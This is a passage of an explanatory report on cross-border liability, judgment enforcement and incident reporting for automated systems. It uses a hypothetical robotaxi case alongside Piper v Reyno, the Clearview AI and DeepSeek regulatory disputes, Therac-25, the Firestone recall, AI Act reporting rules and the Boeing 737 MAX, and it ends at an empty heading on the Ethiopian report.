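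A California court appointed Gaynell Reyno to represent the passengers' estates. She had never met the passengers or their families, and worked as a secretary for the lawyer who filed the lawsuit. She sued Piper and Hartzell in California for negligence and under strict liability. She admitted that she chose the United States because its law was more favourable. Scottish law did not recognise strict liability for such a claim, and it let only relatives sue over a death, and only for the loss of the dead person's support and company. The families sued the owner, the operator and the pilot's estate separately in Britain.

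A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the American claims in October 1979, after Piper and Hartzell had agreed to accept the jurisdiction of the Scottish courts and not to argue that the families had run out of time to sue. An appeals court reversed the dismissal, partly because it believed a court could never send a case to a country whose law was worse for the claimants.

The Supreme Court rejected that rule. Claimants naturally sue where the law suits them best, so if less favourable law elsewhere prevented dismissal, courts could hardly ever dismiss. Judges would also have to compare two countries' laws in detail before deciding whether to hear a case, a task the doctrine was meant to spare them. And even more foreign victims would sue American manufacturers in courts that were already crowded.

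A difference in law can still matter if the other country's remedy is so poor that it is "no remedy at all". Scotland's remedy was adequate because the families could still bring a claim there, though they might receive less money.

The Court then approved the way the trial judge had weighed the practical considerations:

- The records of design, manufacture and testing were in the United States, but the wreckage and the witnesses on maintenance, pilot training and the families' losses were in Britain.
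- Piper and Hartzell could not bring the owner, the operator or the pilot's estate into an American trial, although their defence was that one of these had caused the crash.
- If the manufacturers lost in America and then sought reimbursement in Scotland, the two courts might reach inconsistent findings.
- By the trial judge's analysis, a jury would have had to apply Pennsylvania law to Piper and Scottish law to Hartzell.

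The Court also gave less weight to the claimants' choice of court because they were foreign. A person who sues at home has probably chosen a convenient place, but that assumption is weaker when a Scottish family sues in Pennsylvania. Of the seven justices who took part, five joined the part of the opinion about less favourable law, but only four joined the part that approved the dismissal.

D could make nearly all of these arguments. The taxi, the witnesses and the doctors are in B, and D will want O in the same courtroom so it can blame the narrower passing gap. The comparison is weaker on evidence, because the developer may well hold the most important records about a fault in driving software.

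The Court's argument about deterrence also fits D badly. The Court thought an American trial would add little to the pressure on manufacturers to build safe aircraft. That was plausible for Piper, which also had American customers who could sue it at home. But if D sells only abroad and A's courts dismiss every foreign claim, they will put almost no pressure on D.

European courts have less freedom to send a case away. In *Owusu v Jackson* (2005), a case about a British man injured on a beach in Jamaica, the Court of Justice decided that a court with jurisdiction over a locally based defendant under EU rules cannot decline the case on the ground that a non-EU court would be more suitable. If A were in the EU, D could not use Piper's argument there.

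### Why does a judgment need recognition?

A court in B can order its officers to seize a car or a bank account in B, but not in A. The pedestrian would have to ask a court in A to recognise the judgment (accept that it settles the dispute) and then enforce it against D's property.

Countries have long handled the enforcement of foreign judgments through a mix of treaties, national laws and regional agreements. Mondaq's *The Hague Judgments Convention entered into force in the United Kingdom* calls this mix a "patchwork" in the case of British judgments. The *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), usually called the Hague Judgments Convention, is an attempt at common rules by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation.

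If a judgment qualifies under the Convention, the court in A must enforce it without reconsidering whether B's court decided correctly. That court can refuse on limited grounds, such as fraud, too little notice to the defendant, a serious conflict with A's public policy, or proceedings that broke an agreement to use another country's courts. It can also decline to enforce punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss.

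The Convention covers civil and commercial judgments but excludes administrative matters, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. It also excludes the carriage of passengers, so a passenger injured in O's taxi might not be able to rely on the Convention, even though the pedestrian could.

A judgment must also have one of several listed connections with the country whose court gave it. For example, the defendant may have been based there, or may have argued the case without objecting to jurisdiction in time. For death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, the test is whether "the act or omission directly causing such harm" occurred in that country, regardless of where the harm occurred. This is a problem for victims of defective software, because the developer may have made its mistake in its own country rather than theirs.

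Limited membership is a larger obstacle. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* as in force for the EU except Denmark, and for the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States, Israel and Russia have signed but not ratified it. China and the United Arab Emirates are not listed.

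Someone who won a judgment against WeRide in Madrid or Momenta in Munich therefore could not use the Convention to enforce it in China, and would have to rely on a bilateral treaty or Chinese law. The Convention would not help in the Cayman Islands either, the British territory where WeRide is registered, because Britain has extended it to only one overseas territory, Gibraltar. American states enforce many foreign judgments under their own laws, but generally not foreign fines.

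### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the public internet and sells searches of them. A police officer uploads a picture, and the software returns similar faces with links to where they appeared. In October 2025, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, reported that the company claimed to have more than 60 billion photographs. The group also reported that French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities had fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that Clearview had not challenged any of those decisions.

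The Dutch fine of September 2024 was the largest, at €30.5 million. The Dutch regulator also ordered Clearview to stop the violations or face further penalties of up to €5.1 million. Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, told Reuters that the company had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was "unenforceable" (Insurance Journal, 2024). France had already fined Clearview again in May 2023, after it failed to pay the first fine of €20 million, according to Fortune (2024).

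Mulcaire was probably wrong that the GDPR did not apply, but he was partly right about enforcement. The Hague Judgments Convention would not help the Dutch authority even if the United States joined, because the convention excludes both administrative matters and privacy. The GDPR requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, which might have given the authorities someone to deal with, but a company that intends to ignore European law can ignore this duty too. Clearview did not appoint a representative, and the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, lists this among the violations the Dutch authority found.

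Companies with a local office can also be slow to pay. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in data protection fines but received barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. But those fines fall largely on companies with big Irish operations, so the regulator can expect to collect whatever the courts uphold, while the Dutch authority has no comparable assets to collect from.

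European authorities have therefore looked for other people to pressure. The Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations would break the law by using Clearview, and considered penalising its directors, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reports. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A conviction could make travel to Europe risky for the managers, but would not by itself give the authorities access to money in America.

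Clearview did contest the case in Britain. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal found in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's clients were foreign authorities working on national security and crime.

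The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025, holding in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that a private company does not escape the GDPR by serving foreign states. The law covers foreign companies whose data processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. The judges decided that automated collection and sorting of data for possible later use can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching, and that a company can be covered if its customers do the monitoring. A developer and an operator who are both abroad can therefore come under British law because they search the faces of people in the UK.

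Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes two further disputes, over whether Clearview's processing relates to monitoring by its clients and whether work for foreign states is exempt. Rijo's account relies on Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator in the case.

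No report of a ruling had appeared by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the lower tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified. If it upholds the fine, the Commissioner would then have to collect it from a company in the United States, as the Dutch authority has been trying to do with its own.

### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers a hosted chatbot and publishes open weights. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante called the reply completely insufficient, blocked them from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

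The companies' argument was weaker than Clearview's. The GDPR covers a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU, even if the service is free and the company has no office there. A company is not covered just because Italians can open its website, but DeepSeek's app had been available in Apple's and Google's Italian stores. It disappeared from both at about the time of the Garante's inquiry.

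Under DeepSeek's terms of use at the time, mainland Chinese law applied and disputes went to the courts where its Hangzhou company had its registered office. An Italian business that accepted those terms might have had to sue in Hangzhou. A consumer could probably have sued in Italy, because EU law restricts such clauses in consumer contracts, but would then have needed to have the Italian judgment enforced in China. The terms did not bind the Garante and would not bind a third party harmed by the chatbot's output.

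The block did not affect DeepSeek's open weights, so a hospital in Milan could still download the model and run it on its own computers without sending patients' data to China.

DeepSeek later cooperated with another Italian authority, the competition and consumer regulator, which opened a case in June 2025 over whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts. The regulator closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. A company that wants Italian users has a reason to negotiate even if a fine would be hard to collect. Clearview had no European customers to lose, which may be why it behaved differently.

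### The pedestrian's options

The pedestrian's simplest course is to sue O or its insurer in B, along with the importer and the representative if B is in the EU. B's courts have jurisdiction over all of them, B's law would normally apply, and nobody needs a foreign court to enforce the judgment. The pedestrian needs to sue D only if these defendants cannot pay or are not liable for the full amount.

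If the pedestrian sues D in B and wins, the pedestrian must ask a court in A to enforce the judgment. Suppose both countries had joined the Hague Judgments Convention before the lawsuit began. D would argue that it wrote and tested the update in A, so the act that directly caused the injury did not occur in B. The pedestrian would answer that D sent the update to taxis in B, where it changed how they drove. The treaty's wording leaves room for both arguments. D's lawyers would also object to jurisdiction at the start of the case in B, because defending the case without objecting could make the judgment enforceable in A.

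Suing in A avoids the need to have a foreign judgment recognised, but the pedestrian would have to pay for a lawsuit abroad, and A's courts would use their own rules to choose the law. If A's courts could dismiss a case in favour of a foreign court, as US courts can, D could ask them to send the pedestrian back to B. The pedestrian's lawyer should then ask the court to make D accept B's jurisdiction and give up any time-limit defence, as Piper and Hartzell did. A promise to pay whatever B's court awards would help the pedestrian even more.

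If O pays the pedestrian 900,000 and seeks D's 600,000 share, its contract with D gives O other ways to recover the money. Under the Convention, a judgment on a contract can qualify for enforcement abroad if D was supposed to perform the contract in B. The contract could also require arbitration. More than 170 countries, including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, have joined the 1958 New York Convention on enforcing arbitrators' awards, so an award against D would be enforceable in many places where a judgment might not be.

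O may not need a foreign court if it still owes D money. If O pays D 50,000 a month for software and support, and the contract lets it deduct what D owes, it could recover the 600,000 in a year. D might respond by withholding updates, so O would want the contract to forbid this before it stopped paying.

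## Who must report an incident, and which authority is told?

A court may take years to decide who pays for the pedestrian's injury. Meanwhile, D's update is still running in O's other taxis and in those of D's customers in other countries, so those customers need to hear about the accident much sooner.

O learns of the accident within minutes, but it knows only about its own fleet. D may hear later and know little about the scene, but it supplies several fleets, so it can notice similar accidents in different countries.

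Suppose D has ten customers with 200 taxis each. Before the update, each fleet hit a half-hidden pedestrian about once every two years. The update makes such accidents four times as frequent. Over the next three months, about six in ten operators would have no such accident, and most of the others would have one, which could easily be bad luck. Across all the fleets there would be about five, when D would normally expect one or two, but D would know this only if its customers told it. A regulator with one of these fleets on its roads would know no more than the local operator.

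The two companies may also report to authorities in different countries. O would normally report to an authority in B. Depending on the law, D might have to report to an authority in B or in A, or might not have to report at all.

### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Six Canadian and five American hospitals installed one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. In several of these accidents, a strong beam reached the patient without passing through the part that should have spread or weakened it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs who knew what at the time.

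| Accident | Hospital | Who heard about it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have caused an overdose, and AECL said no. The FDA heard nothing until after the accidents in Tyler |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | AECL and both countries' regulators heard quickly. AECL told other hospitals to check the turntable, but they later said it had not mentioned an injured patient |
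| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | The hospital wrote to AECL in January 1986. AECL replied in February that the machine could not have caused the injury and that it knew of no similar cases |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The hospital called AECL, which said it knew of no other overdoses |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The hospital's physicist reproduced the fault, and AECL reported the accident to the FDA on 15 April |
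| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | AECL and the FDA heard within weeks |

When Tyler first called, AECL, the manufacturer, had already received a question and a lawsuit from Georgia, an accident report from Ontario and a letter from Yakima. Only AECL could connect them, because each hospital knew of its own accident and had AECL's assurance that there were no others.

American law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the FDA. This left the decision to AECL, which thought it had nothing to report because it believed its machine could not give an overdose. Leveson and Turner argue that the first phone call from Georgia should have led to an extensive investigation, and that the first lawsuit should have led to an immediate response.

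Concerns raised in one country also had little effect in the other. After the Hamilton accident, Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau and other bodies recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position. Four more patients received overdoses before the FDA insisted on such a check in February 1987.

The regulators then cooperated easily. On 6 February, an FDA official called his counterpart in Canada's health department, and they agreed to coordinate. Both governments told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and this advice stood until August. In March, AECL, its customers and both countries' regulators met. A Canadian official, who thought the meeting very important, said they reviewed all six accidents and agreed on what to do within a day.

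This suggests that the border was not much of an obstacle once somebody called. But the case involved only 11 machines, in two countries on good terms. Leveson's *Medical Devices: The Therac-25 Story* also points out that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the evidence about AECL's reasons is incomplete.

### Ford, Firestone and the Saudi tyres

AECL mostly failed to connect the incidents it had heard about. Ford and Firestone knew enough about tyre failures abroad to replace the tyres there, but US law did not clearly require them to tell the US regulator.

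Ford sold its Explorer sport utility vehicle with Firestone tyres whose treads sometimes peeled off at speed. In 1999, Ford quietly began replacing them with Goodyear tyres in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries. The Auto Channel (2000), summarising Associated Press reports, reported at least seven deaths in rollover crashes in the Gulf region. Firestone refused to contribute to the US$4.3 million cost of the replacement. It said it had made the tyres properly, but not for the region's heat, fast driving and heavy off-road use.

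EBSCO's *Bridgestone/Firestone Announces Massive Recall* instead says that Firestone started the Saudi recall. The Associated Press version seems more likely, because Firestone would probably not have refused to help pay for its own recall. American lawmakers later investigated reports that Firestone had replaced similar tyres in at least 18 other countries.

The companies did consider whether the American authorities would need to know. A Ford memo of March 1999 recorded that Firestone's lawyers had reservations about notifying Saudi customers. They thought the companies would then have to inform the US Department of Transportation, because they sold the same tyre in the United States. They also feared the Saudi government would treat the notice as an admission of a defect.

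Ford had concerns about Venezuela too. Just Auto describes an internal document of 8 July 1999 warning that the low tyre pressures recommended there might contribute to tread failures. That was ten months before Ford announced a recall in Venezuela and more than a year before the American one.

In August 2000, Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres in the United States. After Firestone declined to extend the recall, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, warned drivers on 1 September about another 1.4 million tyres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Firestone Tire Recall*. NHTSA had by then counted 148 deaths and more than 500 injuries, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. The death count later rose to 271.

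It is hard to know how many of these deaths an earlier report could have prevented. Firestone's explanation about heat and speed might have persuaded NHTSA that the problem was local. In July 1998, an analyst at the US insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 failures of these tyres, but it opened no investigation until May 2000. Still, a report from abroad would have made State Farm's warning harder to overlook.

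Congress responded with the TREAD Act of November 2000, and NHTSA set out the details in its *Reporting of Information About Foreign Safety Recalls and Campaigns* (2002). The rule is now in part 579 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (reproduced by FindLaw). A manufacturer that decides on a safety recall or other safety campaign abroad must tell NHTSA within five working days if it sells or offers an identical or "substantially similar" product in the United States. The duty also applies if a foreign government orders the campaign. A company therefore can't avoid reporting by calling its recall a customer service programme or by giving the foreign model another name.

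The rule helps only the United States. It does not require Ford to tell Saudi Arabia about an American recall. It may also work poorly for software. Replacing tyres involves letters and dealers, but a developer can fix the software in its foreign customers' taxis overnight without telling anyone, and could then argue that it never conducted a "campaign".

### What must companies report now?

Current laws differ in whether they make the operator report as well as the developer, and in how they treat events abroad.

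| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Do foreign events count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Operator of a high-risk system | The developer first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Immediately, which draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours | No express rule |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developer of a high-risk system | Authority of the EU country where the incident occurred | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for some very serious or widespread events | Not if they occur outside the EU |
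| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturer | National device authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health and 2 for a serious public health threat | Corrective action abroad generally counts if the device is also on sale in the EU |
| US Standing General Order on automated driving, as amended in 2025 | Developers and operators that the order names | NHTSA | 5 days for crashes with serious consequences, such as a death or an injured pedestrian; monthly for many lesser ones | No |
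| US vehicle rules, part 579 | Manufacturer | NHTSA | 5 working days after the decision | Yes, for recalls and safety campaigns covering similar products |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier AI model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The law sets no limit on where the incident happens |

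SB 53 has the widest geographical reach but covers few events. It applies only to the general-purpose models trained with the most computing power, and to incidents such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. It would not cover a collision involving O's taxi.

The American order on automated driving covers the taxi's accident most directly, and it requires developers and operators to report separately. If B were the United States, NHTSA could compare the two reports and ask why one company had left out a collision that the other reported. But the order would not require either company to report accidents involving the same software in Madrid or Abu Dhabi.

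### When does the AI Act require a report?

The AI Act's reporting rules apply to anyone who places a system on the EU market, including developers based outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine for failing to comply at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

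An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an injury that puts someone in hospital as serious harm to health. It also covers harm that a human decision helped to cause. If a diagnostic tool wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor who relies on it misses a disease, the developer has to report the incident even though the doctor made the final decision.

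The developer must report a serious incident once it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it must do so within 15 days of when it, or in some cases the operator, becomes aware of the incident. If someone dies, the developer must report as soon as it suspects that its system caused the death. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later, so it has little reason to wait until it is sure.

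This is better than the law that AECL faced, but a developer that sincerely believes its system is safe might still conclude that it has no serious incident to report. The operator's separate duty helps guard against this. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that under the draft guidance, an operator must inform the developer within 24 hours, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the developer does not answer within 24 hours, the operator takes over its reporting duties. Under a similar rule, the hospital in Tyler would have had to report to the FDA itself, whatever AECL said on the telephone.

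The draft guidance limits the duty to report to incidents that occur during intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes "wrong, unexpected use". This is a weakness because D might decide that O's narrower gap was wrong and unexpected, and so report nothing. But D and O will argue, possibly for years, about whether O used the taxi wrongly. It would be safer to make D report first and explain its objection in the report.

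Article 73 also leaves out near misses because it requires actual harm, whereas European device law covers incidents that might have led to death or serious harm. The draft guidance notes that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls an event that could cause harm an "AI hazard" rather than an incident. O's 19 near misses in the week after the update would have been the best warning of the accident, but Article 73 would not have required D to report them. Article 26 would require O to tell D and the authority, and suspend use, if it had reason to think that the taxis presented a risk even when it followed the instructions, but this depends on O recognising the danger.

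The Commission was due to issue its guidance by August 2025 but published only the draft that September. A final version had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. Companies have time, because the high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest. Under the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but developers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

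The amendments narrow what Article 73 covers without changing the article itself. The AI Act has a list of products that it leaves mostly to other laws. Cars were already on it, and the amendments add machinery. By August 2028, the Commission must add matching reporting requirements to the machinery rules. Until then, a factory robot with an AI safety system is outside Article 73. D's taxis would come under the EU's approval rules for automated vehicles, which have their own reporting duties for manufacturers.

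Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission's template for these reports makes clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office.

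### Abu Dhabi's live monitoring

All these duties begin with a company deciding that an event is worth reporting. Abu Dhabi relies less on that decision. According to Bracewell, data on the taxis' movements, incidents and violations go directly to the emirate's transport regulator, which can check them against each permit's conditions while the taxis are driving. Ras Al Khaimah's law requires both continuous monitoring and periodic reports.

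This has clear advantages over a 15-day deadline. An operator cannot hide a collision to protect its permit, and the regulator doesn't have to wait for two companies to agree on what happened. If the data include hard braking, the regulator might also notice near misses. A sudden increase from two near misses beside parked vehicles to 19 would stand out on a graph, even to someone unaware of D's update.

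A regulator that receives data from every taxi needs staff and software to find the few minutes that matter. A company might also reasonably say later that the regulator had the same warning as everyone else. A small country with 50 taxis might do better to require prompt reports of a few well-defined events, including near misses.

Live monitoring also covers only one city. Abu Dhabi's regulator can compare WeRide's taxis with other companies' taxis there, but not with WeRide's taxis in Guangzhou or Madrid. Bracewell describes no arrangement for sharing the data with regulators abroad. WeRide is probably still the only party with records from all three cities, much as AECL was the only party with reports from Georgia, Ontario and Washington State.

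### How reports pass between countries

Within the EU, a national authority that receives a report under Article 73 must immediately notify the Commission, even if the authority takes no action. The article does not require the authority to tell a regulator outside the EU.

Even inside the EU, a report may go to an authority outside the country where the incident happened. If a developer does not know where that was, under the draft guidance it should use the operator's business location. A report about a patient in Belgium could therefore go to the Dutch authority because the hospital group has its office in Rotterdam.

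The 2026 amendments also change who is told when the developer of a high-risk system, or another company in its group, developed the general-purpose model it is built on. The developer then generally reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority, and the AI Office must pass the information to the country where the developer or its representative is located. Suppose an American company with a representative in Dublin sells a hiring tool, built on its own model, that rejects Polish applicants because of their ethnicity. The company would report to the AI Office in Brussels, which would inform Ireland. Poland's authority would have to rely on the employer's report or on the AI Office choosing to tell it.

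The EU has a more direct system for cybersecurity. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected products have had to report serious security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the process. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, through a single website. The national security team that receives the report passes it without delay to the teams in every other EU country where the product is available, unless, in exceptional cases, early disclosure could be harmful.

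D's other customers would need this, because the report goes to the countries that have the product, not only to those that have had an accident. However, the system covers security rather than ordinary unsafe driving, exempts vehicles that have their own approval rules, and does not extend beyond the EU.

Medical device regulators have a wider exchange. Through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, a regulator can send the others a report about a device problem that may affect their patients. Some reports are confidential, so participants can warn each other before they have decided what to tell the public. A regulator forwards a report only if it judges the problem serious enough and likely to matter elsewhere. This keeps the number of reports manageable, but a single puzzling injury, like the one in Georgia, would probably not qualify.

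For AI, the OECD has so far produced a common reporting form but no system for exchanging reports. Its reporting framework of February 2025 lists 29 kinds of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses the framework, so that two countries can describe the same incident in the same way. The Commission tries to align its own reporting with this framework. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident is close to the AI Act's, but it also includes serious harm to communities and serious breaches of laws that protect labour and intellectual property rights, neither of which the AI Act's definition mentions.

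A common form would help regulators compare accidents, but it does not oblige any of them to send a report. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, compiled largely from news stories, so it will leave out a near miss at a quiet junction, though it will probably include a fatal robotaxi crash.

### Following one report from O

Suppose country B has copied the AI Act's reporting rules and applies them to taxis. D also supplies an operator in country C, and that operator received the same update. O's taxi hits the pedestrian on a Monday evening.

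1. O's control room has to recognise a serious incident. If the staff decide that the pedestrian stepped out and that no car could have stopped, they may file it as an ordinary traffic accident.
2. O tells D on Tuesday. D's support desk sees that O had changed the passing gap and may close the case as a customer's mistake, without showing it to the engineers who wrote the update.
3. O also tells B's authority. Its report describes a taxi hitting a pedestrian. Unless O mentions the update, the authority has no reason to think that other countries are at risk.
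4. D's engineers look for similar events in other fleets. They can do this only if D's customers send it their records. If C's operator keeps its near misses to itself, D may find nothing.
5. D reports to B's authority within 15 days. It does not have to tell A, because the accident happened elsewhere, or C, because nobody there has been hurt yet.
6. B's authority decides whether to warn A and C. No rule requires this, and it may not know that C has the same taxis.

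The report could stop at any of these steps without anyone breaking a clear rule. A contract could help at the second and fourth steps. O and its counterpart in C could agree to report every near miss to D within a week, and D could promise to tell all its customers about any serious accident within two days.

B's authority could also protect its own public by granting D a permit to run taxis there only if D reports serious accidents and safety-related software changes from every country where the same software runs. B would then hear about an accident in C, but C would hear about the one in B only if it had set the same condition.

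## Who investigates, and who can obtain the evidence?

B's authority may know within a day that O's taxi hit a pedestrian, but finding out why could take months, partly because the evidence is in two countries. Air accident investigators have long dealt with evidence spread across countries, under rules that give each country involved a defined role.

### Who takes part in an air accident investigation?

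Under ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It can hand over all or part of the work to another country if that country agrees. If the crash happens outside any country's territory, such as in mid-ocean, the country where the aircraft is registered leads. The investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to the accident.

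The leading country must quickly notify the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture (the country of the company that does the final assembly). Each of them can appoint an accredited representative, normally one of its own official investigators. The representative can bring advisers, including people whom the manufacturer proposes, so Boeing's engineers can join an investigation abroad as part of the American team. The representatives and their advisers can:

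- visit the scene and examine the wreckage
- suggest questions for witnesses
- take part in reading the flight recorders
- get copies of all pertinent documents
- attend tests and simulations
- join the discussions about causes and recommendations.

In return, they must hand over all the relevant information they have, and they cannot reveal findings without the leading country's consent. A country whose citizens died has narrower rights. Its expert can visit the scene and follow the investigation's progress, but sees only the facts the leading country has approved for release.

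The leading country then sends a draft report to the other participating countries. They have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The leading country must include the substance of their comments in the report or, if they prefer, attach the comments.

These rules let a manufacturer help investigate its own product, which is a conflict of interest. But investigators could hardly understand a modern airliner without the people who designed it, and a government investigator supervises their work.

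### Why do investigators avoid assigning blame?

The only purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents, and countries must keep it separate from any proceedings about blame or liability. A mechanic who expects to be prosecuted may hide a mistake, and mechanics elsewhere may then repeat it.

The annex therefore protects cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and the investigators' own analysis. A country can release these for another purpose, such as a trial, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. Victims can read the final report, which the country leading the investigation should publish within a year if possible. They would normally request maintenance records from the airline rather than the investigators.

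An investigation is harder to keep independent when the government of the country leading it is under suspicion. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, points out that a state may run the airline, regulate it or manage the air traffic, and that this can slow an investigation or narrow its scope. In March 2026, ICAO adopted guidance for such conflicts of interest, which suggests delegating the investigation or inviting other countries to observe it. The amendment applies from November 2028.

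### The software in the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is probably aviation's closest parallel to D's taxis, since Boeing designed its automatic control software in the United States and airlines all over the world operated it. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, further forward on the wings, and these tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. It worked as follows:

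1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.
2. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again about five seconds later.

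The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single broken sensor could make it repeatedly push the nose down on a normal flight. Pilots could stop it by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail and turning a wheel by hand instead. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the system was largely unknown before the first crash.

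### The crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and on the next flight the plane's MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the stabilizer trim motor and landed safely. Their report to the mechanics left out important details, including that they had needed to switch off the motor.

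Lion Air flew the aircraft again the next morning. It crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November about faulty sensor readings. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add the procedure to their manuals. Neither document named MCAS, which Boeing explained to airlines a few days later. According to Aviation Week, regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, required airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but not formal training.

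In December, the FAA estimated that without a correction the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi, and one of its sensors failed almost immediately. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew switched off the motor, as Boeing had advised. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for the pilots to turn the wheel by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

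### Who grounded the aircraft?

| Date in March 2019 | Who stopped the flights | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines, for its own fleet | Offered to help investigate |
| 11 | China, then Indonesia | Told other countries that it still considered the aircraft airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the European Union and others | Said it had no basis for a grounding |
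| 13 | Canada, then the United States | Grounded the aircraft |

The FAA acted after satellite tracking and wreckage from the scene showed similarities between the two crashes. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*.

The FAA knew the design best, but it was among the last major regulators to act. It wanted evidence of a common cause, while China acted on the resemblance between two crashes of a new model. The FAA's caution is harder to defend because it had already estimated the risk of further crashes. If B's regulator suspects D's update, it would be unwise to wait for A to act.

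### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

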